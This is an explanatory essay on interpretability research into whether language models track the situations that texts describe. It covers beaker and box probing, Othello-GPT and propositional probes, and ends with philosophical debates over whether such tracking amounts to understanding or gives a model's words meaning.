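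They then edited the activations, using two texts with the same seven beakers. The first text ended with an instruction that emptied the first beaker, and the second text ended with one that emptied the second beaker. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. The edited activations correspond to a situation in which both beakers are empty, which neither text describes. A sensible next instruction should not pour, drain or mix the contents of either. Without the edit, 29 to 38 per cent of T5's instructions met this condition, and with it 75 per cent did. For BART the share rose from 16 to 20 per cent to 58 per cent. The models therefore used the information in those activations when they wrote the next line, though far from reliably.

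### How much of the beaker score was tracking

Kim and Schuster re-examined the cases where the Alchemy probe had succeeded. An instruction changes at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7 per cent of the tested beakers still had their initial contents. Many of the others were empty, often because of an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which leaves the beaker empty whatever it held before. These two types of easy case made up 87.6 per cent of the total, and the probe got 86.8 per cent of them right. In the remaining 12.4 per cent, the answer depends on combining the initial contents with later changes, and the probe got 3.1 per cent of these cases right.

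This reanalysis removes most of the support that the beaker scores gave to tracking. The editing experiment remains better evidence, because it shows that activations on a beaker's description affect the output. But it involves only emptied beakers, so a simple "empty" mark, set by the word "drain", could explain the result. Li, Nye and Andreas's error analysis also gives little support for tracking in BART. The probe was wrong about 13.3 per cent of the beakers that no instruction had changed and 44.6 per cent of those that an instruction had changed. The probe itself may have caused some of these errors, since a more powerful decoder trained to write out the final contents got all seven beakers right in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 7.6 per cent for the linear probe.

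Kim and Schuster designed a test without these shortcuts. Seven numbered boxes hold everyday objects, up to twelve operations put in, take out or move objects, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No operation empties a box outright. The objects come from a list of a hundred nouns, so associations such as eggs with bowls don't help. In a harder variant, an instruction moves "the contents" of one box to another without listing them, so the model must work out from the earlier text what moved. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained mainly on text, failed. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had also trained on large amounts of code, showed a non-trivial ability to track the objects. A small T5 model learned the task through further training and carried some of the ability over to new objects and longer sequences.

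Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, extended this comparison to openly available models and again found that training on code helped. More recent evidence suggests that the boxes test was harder than tracking a story because of its programme-like format. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote templates for short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves keys, letters and photos between bags and drawers. They gave the same stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one. When asked where an object had ended up, participants answered correctly 87 per cent of the time for one object in one place and 65 per cent for three objects with interleaved moves.

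To test the models, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities of two continuations, one of which had the character pick up the object from the right place. A model with 410 million weights reached human level, and two models with about 70 billion were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. In several of the published examples, however, the wrong continuation names a container that the story has not mentioned, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring words already in the story. The training data of the smaller models also included code, so the study cannot show whether natural-language text alone would have been enough for their performance.

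### Which property belongs to which item

A model that follows a story must also connect each property with the right item, which is called binding. "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru" has the same names and countries as "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos", so a probe that detects only which names and countries occur cannot distinguish the two.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build on earlier evidence that the activation on each of these words has two parts, one for the word's content and one that links it with its partner:

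activation("Alice") = content("Alice") + link 1
activation("Laos") = content("Laos") + matching link 1

When a text pairs one person with Laos and Bob with Peru, the model's activations for "Bob" and "Peru" carry a different pair of links from those for the other person and "Laos". To find the part of the activations that carries the links, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the pairs, which left the model choosing between Laos and Peru at random. They then searched for changes that restored the right answers. In Tulu-2-13b, which has 5,120 activations at each layer, changes along 50 directions were enough. When they swapped two people's activations along these directions, the model answered as if the people had exchanged countries.

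They combined these links with probes for names, countries, foods and jobs to recover whole statements, such as "Alice lives in Laos", from the activations. Each text described two people with three properties each. The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences. They scored the results by overlap, which is the number of statements in both the recovered and true sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 on new template texts, 0.90 on short stories and 0.78 on Spanish translations of the stories. When they replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the overlap on the templates fell to about 0.33. Finding every name and property but pairing half of them wrongly would give the same score, because three of the six recovered statements would be right and the two sets together would contain nine.

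The probes also kept working when the model gave wrong answers. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template texts, and the share of texts for which the model answered every question correctly fell from 100 to 7 per cent. The probes still recovered every statement in 98 per cent of the texts. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model has lost track of the text. The method has a narrow range, though, because the facts never change during a text, and with three people the measure of linkage no longer clearly separated the second person from the third.

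### Following changes and beliefs

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the box task again to study how models handle changes. They examined activations on the last word before the answer, as in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes tested for the location of every object, and its accuracy on objects mentioned in the text was below 30 per cent, with chance at about 12. Another set tested only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and its accuracy was close to 90 per cent, with chance at 50. The models appear to gather the facts about one box when the question arrives, rather than keep a running record of every box. Othello-GPT rebuilds its board from the whole list of moves, whereas these models seem to work out only the part of the situation that they need.

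Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on a purer task, predicting where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Those models did combine the changes across their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to do this with the box instructions because the instructions name the objects, which a model can then retrieve.

The shortcut has a cost when an object leaves a box. Tang and colleagues found that the models mark the removed object's name, and that the mark makes the object less likely to appear in any answer, whichever box the question is about. The original box test could not expose this, because each object occurred only once and removing it from one box meant removing it from the whole situation. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text and counted how often the object wrongly disappeared from the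 answer:

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the activations brought the object back in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. The larger model almost always handled the third kind, so some of these faults become rarer with scale. Even so, the original test did not reveal that the method behind the right answers goes wrong in other situations.

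Stories also contain beliefs that differ from the facts. For example, a chemist might fill a beaker and leave the room, and a colleague might empty it while she is away. Someone following this story must keep track of both what the beaker contains and what the chemist believes it contains. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) attributes a model's handling of such beliefs to a kind of retrieval that researchers had already found in the box task. Tang and colleagues describe this retrieval as a process in which the model stores a number for each item's position in the text, uses that number to look back when the question arrives, and copies the word it finds there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported in 2025 that models make such links in at least three ways, including by position. A positive result here would show that a model follows the chemist's beliefs as part of the story,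 but not whether the model has beliefs of its own.

### What the 2021 authors meant by "meaning"

Li, Nye and Andreas present their paper as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. They claim that text-trained models represent meaning "in a specific sense", namely that their activations encode the information state of a text. However, Bender and Koller's definition ties meaning to speakers' intentions, and the probes tested only for the contents of beakers and rooms. The result could therefore be correct without contradicting Bender and Koller's conclusion. It does count against the stronger view that text-only training can give a model nothing beyond patterns in the words.

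Information states come from dynamic semantics, the tradition of Heim and Kamp, in which the meaning of a sentence is an update. An update is a rule that takes any information state and gives the state that results from adding the sentence:

update_s(I) = I′

Finding I′ in the activations after one text is evidence about a single application of the rule. To show that a model has the rule, researchers would have to vary the starting state and check that the result changes correctly. "Drain the fourth beaker" leaves the beaker empty whatever it held. Pouring and mixing are better tests because their results depend on the earlier contents, but the probe nearly always failed on them.

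Of the three claims, the 2021 result bears on situation understanding. The researchers assumed public-language meaning when they worked out the right answers from what "drain" and "pour" ordinarily mean. The instructions would have had that meaning even if the probe had found nothing.

The result cannot support the claim that the model's words refer to anything, because the beakers exist only in the text. The same limit applies to the boxes and the tidied rooms. If a chemist described seven beakers on her bench and happened to use the same words as one of the Alchemy texts, the model would compute the same activations for both texts, and every probe and edit would give the same result, although only her text is about actual beakers.

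### Four checks on a tracking claim

When a paper or a company reports that a model keeps track of a situation, these checks help to establish what the test measured:

- New combinations: the items and places should not already belong together in ordinary text. Drożdż and Heilbron swapped the keys and letters in their stories for invented words such as "rint", and for unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. The models' accuracy stayed within three percentage points.
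- Long texts: accuracy should hold as changes accumulate and irrelevant text comes between them. *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a model following an account that locks after three failed logins. The more filler there was between the failures, the more strongly the activations indicated a locked account, whether or not it was locked. The post also offers a way to tell whether the model or the probe is at fault, which is to train two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should make the same mistake, but they agreed in only 34 per cent of the cases that the original probe had got wrong. This suggests that there was no count to read.
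- Contradictory updates: the test should include items that leave and return, items with the same name, and instructions that the situation makes impossible. The order of the changes should affect the right answer.
- Edited states: after an edit, the output should change for the edited item and stay the same for the others. The edit should also reach states that depend on several earlier steps, such as a mixture of two liquids, because a single mark can produce an empty beaker.

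## Deciding whether keeping track amounts to understanding

A language model may track a situation and use what it tracks to choose its output. Othello-GPT does this with its game board, at least when trained on millions of random games. Whether it therefore understands anything depends on what else "understanding" requires, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

### From a board to the world

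Andrew Ng requires little more than keeping track for a model to count as understanding. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, he infers from Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board that language models understand the world to some extent, though he regards the question as philosophical.

He also considers an argument against his view, the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In Ng's version, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and translates Chinese notes into English by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. Searle compared a computer to this person, who appears to understand Chinese but doesn't. Ng gives the common reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper may understand Chinese even though no part of it does, just as he understands machine learning though no single neuron in his brain does.

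A world-state finding can't settle this dispute. It is evidence about whether a network following its rulebook keeps a record of the board, but Searle meant his argument to apply to every rulebook, including one with such a record. Someone who accepts his argument will therefore hold that Othello-GPT tracks the board without understanding it. Those who reject it still have to explain which rulebooks are enough for understanding, and Ng says only that the model of the world must be sufficiently complex.

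### Three kinds of understanding and the evidence for each

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, supply the theory that Ng leaves out. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the system connects, and for each kind they name a mechanism that researchers could find inside a network.

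Conceptual understanding connects the different ways of presenting one thing. The evidence for it is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that responds to all of them. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it was strongest only when the input was about that bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This matters to Beckmann and Queloz because a direction that merely correlates with mentions of the bridge might not affect the model's behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet could process images, so the example doesn't involve a model trained only on text.

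State-of-the-world understanding connects things and properties into facts. A network can store a lasting fact, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, as a link between two features in its weights. It can also represent facts that change as the input continues, and the main example is Othello-GPT. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares this network to a climate simulation. The sceptic argues that a classifier could find jet streams in the simulation's numbers, even though no variable represents a jet stream and nobody would say the simulation understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores each square's contents in a form that a linear probe can read, that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, as the squares do on the board, and that editing the network's representation of the board changes its moves.

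The argument from layout is the weakest of these. Beckmann and Queloz didn't test whether the network uses the layout, and the original Othello researchers had found a fainter version of it even when they trained probes on random transformations of the moves. The editing result is much stronger, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because altering the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. The reply therefore rests mainly on the network having a separate, easily readable variable for each square.

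Beckmann and Queloz also credit Othello-GPT with grasping the board as a connected whole. Their evidence is that the preferred move of the network trained on championship games depended on distant squares, whereas that of the network trained on random games depended only on the squares that made the move legal. But the championship network represents the board less accurately and scored zero on the compression test. Its reliance on distant squares may reflect expert players' strategy, but it doesn't show that the network has a more coherent picture of the game.

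Principled understanding connects many facts under a rule. The evidence for it is a circuit, a group of network parts that together carry out a general procedure. Neel Nanda and colleagues found one in a small network that learned addition modulo 113, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113 (55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13). At first the network got only its training sums right. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

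The network had learned to turn numbers into angles, so that adding two numbers became turning round a circle twice. In simplified form, its score for each possible answer c to a + b is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

On each circle, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, and passing 113 means going round again. On the slowest circle, where k = 1, the right answer, 13, would score 1 and the neighbouring answer, 12, would score 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by adding the scores from five circles that turn at different speeds, since only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The researchers measured how much this circuit and the rest of the network each contributed by switching off one or the other. Beckmann and Queloz count the circuit as principled understanding because it replaces a long list of memorised sums with a procedure that also works for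 new ones.

### What a record of states leaves out

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a system could track objects, their states and how those states change, and still lack the understanding that people have. They base this argument on three examples from philosophy. They leave open whether AI models might understand in some other way.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after falling, so that chains of them can carry signals. It tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input chain and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a signal runs down a particular branch. Asked why a domino in that branch never falls, an observer who had tracked every domino could answer that its neighbour never fell, and could trace the causes back to the first domino. The more informative answer,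 which tracking alone leaves out, is that 641 is prime. This explains the whole pattern and lets the observer predict that the branch will also stay upright for 643, another prime, without following any dominoes.

The second example is about proofs. Henri Poincaré remarked that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi use Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

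x² + 4yz = p

where p is the prime. If p is 13, there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z exchanges the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged. Whenever the number of triples is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and in that triple y equals z. This makes p a sum of two squares, in this case 3² + 2². Zagier uses a second and less obvious way of pairing the triples to show that their number is always odd.

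A reader can check each of these steps without seeing why anyone would think of those triples. Gupta and Pruthi draw on the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that go with understanding a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step was natural and outlining the strategy. A record of the valid steps in order doesn't provide any of these abilities.

Their last example comes from Karl Popper. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump inwards. He was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at specific frequencies. A student could picture the orbits and jumps correctly without knowing what Bohr was trying to explain, but Popper would say the student doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

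These examples count more against some claims than others. A proof and a physical theory are products of reasoning, so we expect someone who understands them to know the reasons behind them. If a story mentions a key under a mat, much of what we expect from a reader is to know where the key is and what follows from that. Stories involve reasons too, such as why someone hid the key, but a reader could track the character's aims and beliefs as further parts of the situation.

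Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that "641 is prime" could be a state that a model tracks. They object that if anything can be a state, no evidence could count against the theory that world models provide understanding. This is a good objection to the general theory but a weaker one to a specific finding, because a researcher who thinks a network represents primality can train a probe for it and edit the representation the probe finds, and the experiment may fail.

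The dominoes also raise a difficulty for Beckmann and Queloz. The domino machine uses one procedure for every number it has room for, and that procedure causes its answers, yet few people would say it understands prime numbers. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the addition network learned its procedure from examples, whereas someone designed the machine. In that case, the evidence for principled understanding must include how the circuit arose as well as how it works.

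### Two systems with the same map

Learning and using what one has learned are the subject of Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. Wu grants that a system has a meaningful representation, uses it and can draw new conclusions from it. She then asks which other abilities the evidence supports, and sets out the answer in a table, which reads as follows in condensed form:

| What researchers have established | Ability this supports | Ability that needs further evidence |
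|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects its output | Recognising it across those variations | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| The system has a procedure that applies a rule or structure correctly | Giving answers throughout the procedure's domain, including untested cases | Discovering that rule or structure |
| The system repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning and applying what a description supplies | Learning the same things from examples |
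| The system repeatedly learns from observations that identify the answer | Learning from such observations, for similar targets | Choosing which observations to make |
| The system keeps and reuses what it has learned across stated interruptions | Retaining it under those conditions | Retaining it for longer or in other conditions |

Wu's main example has two systems, which we can call the map user and the mapmaker. Both have the same program for finding routes and the same map of six places, stored as a table of which places are directly connected. The program checks the starting place's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, so it always finds the shortest route.

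Suppose the map joins places A to F in a line. Both systems will answer that the route from A to D has three steps, even if nobody has asked before. They give the same answer to every question about connections and routes, so more questions about this map can't reveal any difference between them.

Now both receive reports about a different area with the same six place names. The reports state whether each of the fifteen possible connections between the places exists. The mapmaker records this in a new table, but the map user has no procedure for doing so and keeps its old map. If A and D are directly connected in the new area, the mapmaker gives a one-step route and the map user still gives a three-step route. The reports are always enough to pick out the right map from the 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible ones, so the map user doesn't fail for lack of information.

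In a similar example, a system can learn from a description but not from observations. Devices have four features, each present or absent, and a category depends on one of six possible rules, such as "trigger and charge". If someone states any of these rules, the system can learn it and apply it to all sixteen kinds of device. But it can't work out the rule from labelled examples, although six well-chosen ones would be enough.

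Wu agrees that these examples aren't evidence about any particular network, since she stipulates that one system fails. They do show that using a representation perfectly doesn't logically guarantee the ability to acquire another one. Researchers can still find good evidence for that ability by studying how a network learns.

Wu places Othello-GPT in the second row. The network uses a board representation to predict moves, which supports Ng if he means only that. The finding doesn't show that the network could work out another game's rules from examples, but being unable to do so wouldn't show that it doesn't understand Othello. Someone who grew up in a town may understand its streets without being able to survey another town. Wu takes no position on what having a concept requires.

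Beckmann and Queloz make a related distinction between crystallized understanding, which a network acquires in training, and fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. They say that ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case, is usually harder for language models than for people. Models have since improved a great deal on the original puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set in 2025. Wu would count success on ARC as evidence of learning from examples, but she credits the whole system tested, including any program that searches for or checks solutions.

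### A test on new tasks

If a network understands the situation behind its data, we might expect it to use that understanding when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. The probe trains the network a little further on a new task and examines how it generalises, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

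For Othello, the researchers give each board position a random label, 0 or 1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board therefore have the same label. They train the network on a small number of labelled lists, ask it to label others, and repeat the process with new random labels. They then calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

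A network that gives every list the same label scores 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing state, so the researchers need both scores. The test compares only which inputs share a state, so the result doesn't depend on whether the network represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

The networks trained on Othello tended to generalise by which moves were legal next, not by the state of the board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network with this tendency will treat them alike. One possible reason is that Othello-GPT works out the board in its earlier layers and the legal moves in its later ones, so a little further training draws on whatever is closest to the output. The result shows that a network can represent the board and use it for one task without readily applying it to others, so it doesn't show that the representation is missing.

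The researchers' more striking example is planetary motion. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which gave very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from laws of motion and a force that also explains much else:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting many different suns, choosing masses, positions and velocities that gave orbits like those of known planets outside the solar system. They wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations and trained a network to predict the next positions. The training data came to 20 billion tokens, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026).

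The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of forces, it predicted other forces badly. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the predictions. The resulting formula did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one part of the data to another. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different cases instead of one physical law.

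It is less clear that this network tracked the planets' positions well. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, the representations of neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token representations with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. When they plotted a circular orbit from these representations, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

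Newton's law requires the distance between two bodies, and a network with a poor map of positions can't calculate that distance accurately. Its failure may therefore reflect bad tracking as much as a lack of physical understanding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a non-linear form. They also probed only the tokens' initial representations, which later layers could improve.

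They then trained networks on coordinates that had not been divided into intervals, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use. They report that networks with a long history fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and networks with only the most recent positions developed representations of force, as Newton's theory requires. Over a short time step Δt, two positions are indeed enough to calculate the next:

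r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. This task was easier than the original test because Liu and colleagues kept GM the same for every orbit, so the planet's acceleration depended only on its position. The comparison still shows that networks can predict the same orbits accurately using different procedures. Which procedure a network learns may depend on how much of the past it can use.

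### Understanding in degrees and in pieces

These results suggest that a network may understand some aspects of a situation and not others. David Freeborn develops this idea in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On his account, a system understands a property of a thing if it has an adequate internal model of that thing, tracks the property without memorising it, has stable links between the model's terms and the thing, and can use the model to derive the property at least approximately.

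To distinguish memorising from understanding, Freeborn asks whether a hypothesis H makes the data D shorter to describe:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

The length of a description, L, is measured in bits. The complete table of sums modulo 113 has 113², or 12,769, entries. Listing them at about 6.8 bits each takes roughly 87,000 bits, but a short program can generate the whole table. Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, because a system could compress an accidental pattern in its training data. The pattern must also hold in new data from the same source. Freeborn allows degrees of understanding. On this account, Kepler understood planetary motion better than the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had excellent observations but no model from which to derive them, and Newton understood it better than Kepler.

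Othello-GPT plausibly meets these conditions for the contents of the board. It predicts legal moves in games that it can't have memorised, the probe directions link its activations to squares, and the editing experiments show that it uses these directions. But Freeborn argues that deep learning systems usually have what he calls fractured understanding, which is reliable in separate areas but not unified by a few general principles. The many neurons in Othello-GPT that respond to particular squares and lines fit this description well. Freeborn is cautious about extending his account to language models, and he separates the question of whether they understand language from the question of whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

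Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but together they must return one verdict. We normally assume that someone who can explain a subject can also make predictions and diagnose problems in it, because one body of understanding supports all these abilities. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support them, so success at one is weaker evidence that the model has the others.

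Beckmann and Queloz had already described examples of this mixture. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that places the sum near 92 and another that gives its last digit as 5. Together they produce the right answer, 95. In other cases a poor mechanism overrides a better one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the form of a logical argument, but models are less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to its content.

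In their newer account, understanding consists of sound circuitry that the model uses reliably and in the right cases, and that controls the output. This condition matters late in an Othello game, when the network often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Some of its correct moves may therefore come from its representation of the board and others from a shortcut, and we can't tell which from the moves alone.

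Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't avoid such questions by refusing to talk about understanding. A doctor who receives an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. She can't tell from a score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark whether the model is relying on superficial cues in this case. If she asks whether it has picked up the causes of the disease and would respond correctly to relevant changes, she is asking whether it understands, even if she avoids the word. A sceptic could agree that she needs to distinguish these kinds of processing but still deny that the better kind amounts to understanding in Searle's sense. Queloz and Beckmann's argument is strongest as a reason to investigate what produces a model's answers.

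### Necessity and sufficiency under each account

We can now ask whether each account needs a world state, and whether finding one that the model uses would be enough:

| Account or test | Does understanding require a world state? | Is a tracked and used state enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and Queloz | Yes for state-of-the-world understanding, no for the other two kinds | Yes for state-of-the-world understanding, no for principled understanding |
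| Gupta and Pruthi | They leave open other routes to understanding | No, because it can leave out reasons and purposes |
| Wu | It depends on the ability in question | Yes for uses within its domain, no for learning new structures |
| *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* | It requires an internal model, though not necessarily the one that a probe looked for | Nearly, if the state also supports predictions without memorisation |
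| Queloz and Beckmann | It requires sound circuitry, which may include a world state | Only if it reliably controls the relevant output |
| Vafa and colleagues' test | No, because the test examines only how the network generalises | No, as the Othello result shows |

These accounts differ from a purely behavioural one on whether keeping track is necessary for understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible input. It could answer any question about a story without working out what happens in it. If understanding is just giving the right answers, this machine understands the story. On the accounts of Freeborn and of Beckmann and Queloz it doesn't, because it looks up each answer separately.

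Despite these disagreements, world-state findings bear more directly on situation understanding than on public-language meaning or reference. Researchers use probes to look for information about how things stand in a described situation, and a model must grasp this to understand the situation. Someone who thinks tracking isn't enough can still accept it as partial progress toward understanding and name the further ability to test. No such test will settle whether Searle was right, since his argument doesn't depend on which abilities a system has. A positive result in Othello also can't establish that a large language model tracks ordinary stories equally well.

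The disagreement suggests a better experiment on stories. Suppose a model reads that Anna left her only key under the mat and that a thief later took it. A probe might recover the key's new location, and editing that state might change the model's answer about where the key is. Researchers could then check whether the same edit changes its answers about whether Anna can get in, whether she ought to change the lock, and what a neighbour who watched the thief could tell her. If the answers change together, in stories unlike those in training, the model is probably using one representation of the situation for all of them. If only the answer about the key's location changes, the model uses the edited state to answer that question, and its other answers probably come from somewhere else.

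## Deciding whether a model's words have meaning

Suppose a language model reads the story about Anna's key and then outputs "The thief has the key". Probes and edits might show that the model was tracking the key, but they wouldn't settle whether the sentence means anything. That question has three versions: whether the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, whether the model means anything by it as a person would, and whether the model's internal states have meaning through their relations to one another, as conceptual role theorists claim. World-state findings matter very little for the sentence's English meaning and a great deal for the conceptual role of the states.

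### Meaning inherited from a source

A photocopied page of a biography is meaningful, although the photocopier understands nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this observation to language models. They call meaning basic when it comes directly from a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions, and derivative when it comes through a causal chain leading back to such a writer. A biographer who writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" produces a sentence with basic meaning, and every printed copy has derivative meaning. The copies mean what the original means even if nobody intended to make them, as when a loose page flies into a faulty photocopier.

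They then consider the n-gram model, a very simple kind of language model that chooses each word by looking only at the n − 1 words before it:

P(next word | previous n − 1 words) = count(previous n − 1 words, then next word) / count(previous n − 1 words)

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from its training text. If n is 1,000, a run of 999 words hardly ever occurs twice in that text, so the model usually gives a probability of 1 to the word that followed the run there. The model then copies its source word for word, and its output is as meaningful as a photocopy of that source.

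If n is 1, the model ignores the context and draws single words at random. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but the strings are nearly always gibberish. If the model produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald would regard this as an accident, like wind blowing sand dunes into the shape of a sentence. If n is 2 or 3, the model copies short phrases intact, but they think its longer sentences are probably not meaningful.

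Modern language models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so they can't just be copying whole sentences. To show that a new sentence can still have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random from its texts. From the Shakespeare sentence it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, so it must mean something. The name comes from one source and the rest from another.

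Preserving grammar isn't enough to make a model's words meaningful, because swapping words within a grammatical pattern can produce nonsense such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald also require the process that generates the text to be sensitive to whether its sources are intelligible. Their rough test is whether a model reliably produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. They think it extremely plausible that today's models pass.

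Neither the photocopier nor the name-swapping program represents anything about Shakespeare's life. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a system can produce meaningful text without understanding or world knowledge. If they are right, "The thief has the key" has its ordinary meaning whether or not the model tracked the key. Tracking the story may help explain how a large model produces intelligible sentences, but their account requires only that it produce them reliably.

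A world state isn't enough for public-language meaning either. Othello-GPT processes its sixty moves as arbitrary numbers. If the researchers had matched those numbers with invented squiggles instead of names such as "D3", the training, probes and edits would have produced the same results, but the squiggles would have had no conventional meaning.

### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić also hold that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meaning, but they don't treat it as a second-hand kind. They begin with three propositions that can't all be true:

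- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- An output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Sceptics deny that a chatbot's outputs are meaningful because they think meaning requires an intention and chatbots have none. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent that has intentions. Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning doesn't require an intention, even when people speak.

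Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. In standard psychological models of speech, the concept a speaker has in mind activates a word in memory, the activation spreads to related words, and sometimes the speaker says one of those instead. Someone who intends to talk about cats may say "Rats belong to the family felidae". She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet her sentence is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz. Similarly, a doctor might text a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm" when he meant the message for his child. A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly say she followed his instructions.

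In these cases a sentence has a meaning its speaker didn't intend, but both speakers were trying to say something in English, so the cases don't show that a system with no intentions at all could produce a meaningful sentence. Stone and Stojnić therefore need to explain what gives words their meaning. They propose that a system produces a particular word if it selects an item with the right causal history. For example, English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and the other began in Middle English as an imitation of noise. Which one a person utters depends on which entry in her mental dictionary led to the utterance.

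A language model starts with the same numbers for "racket" every time, but its later activations depend on the words nearby. Training pushes occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction and occurrences near "din" and "banging" in another. Stone and Stojnić think there is strong evidence that language models distinguish word senses in this way, although the two studies they cite examined BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences. Researchers testing for this requirement can look inside a model for a record of which word is in use, but a probe for the location of Anna's key wouldn't find that record.

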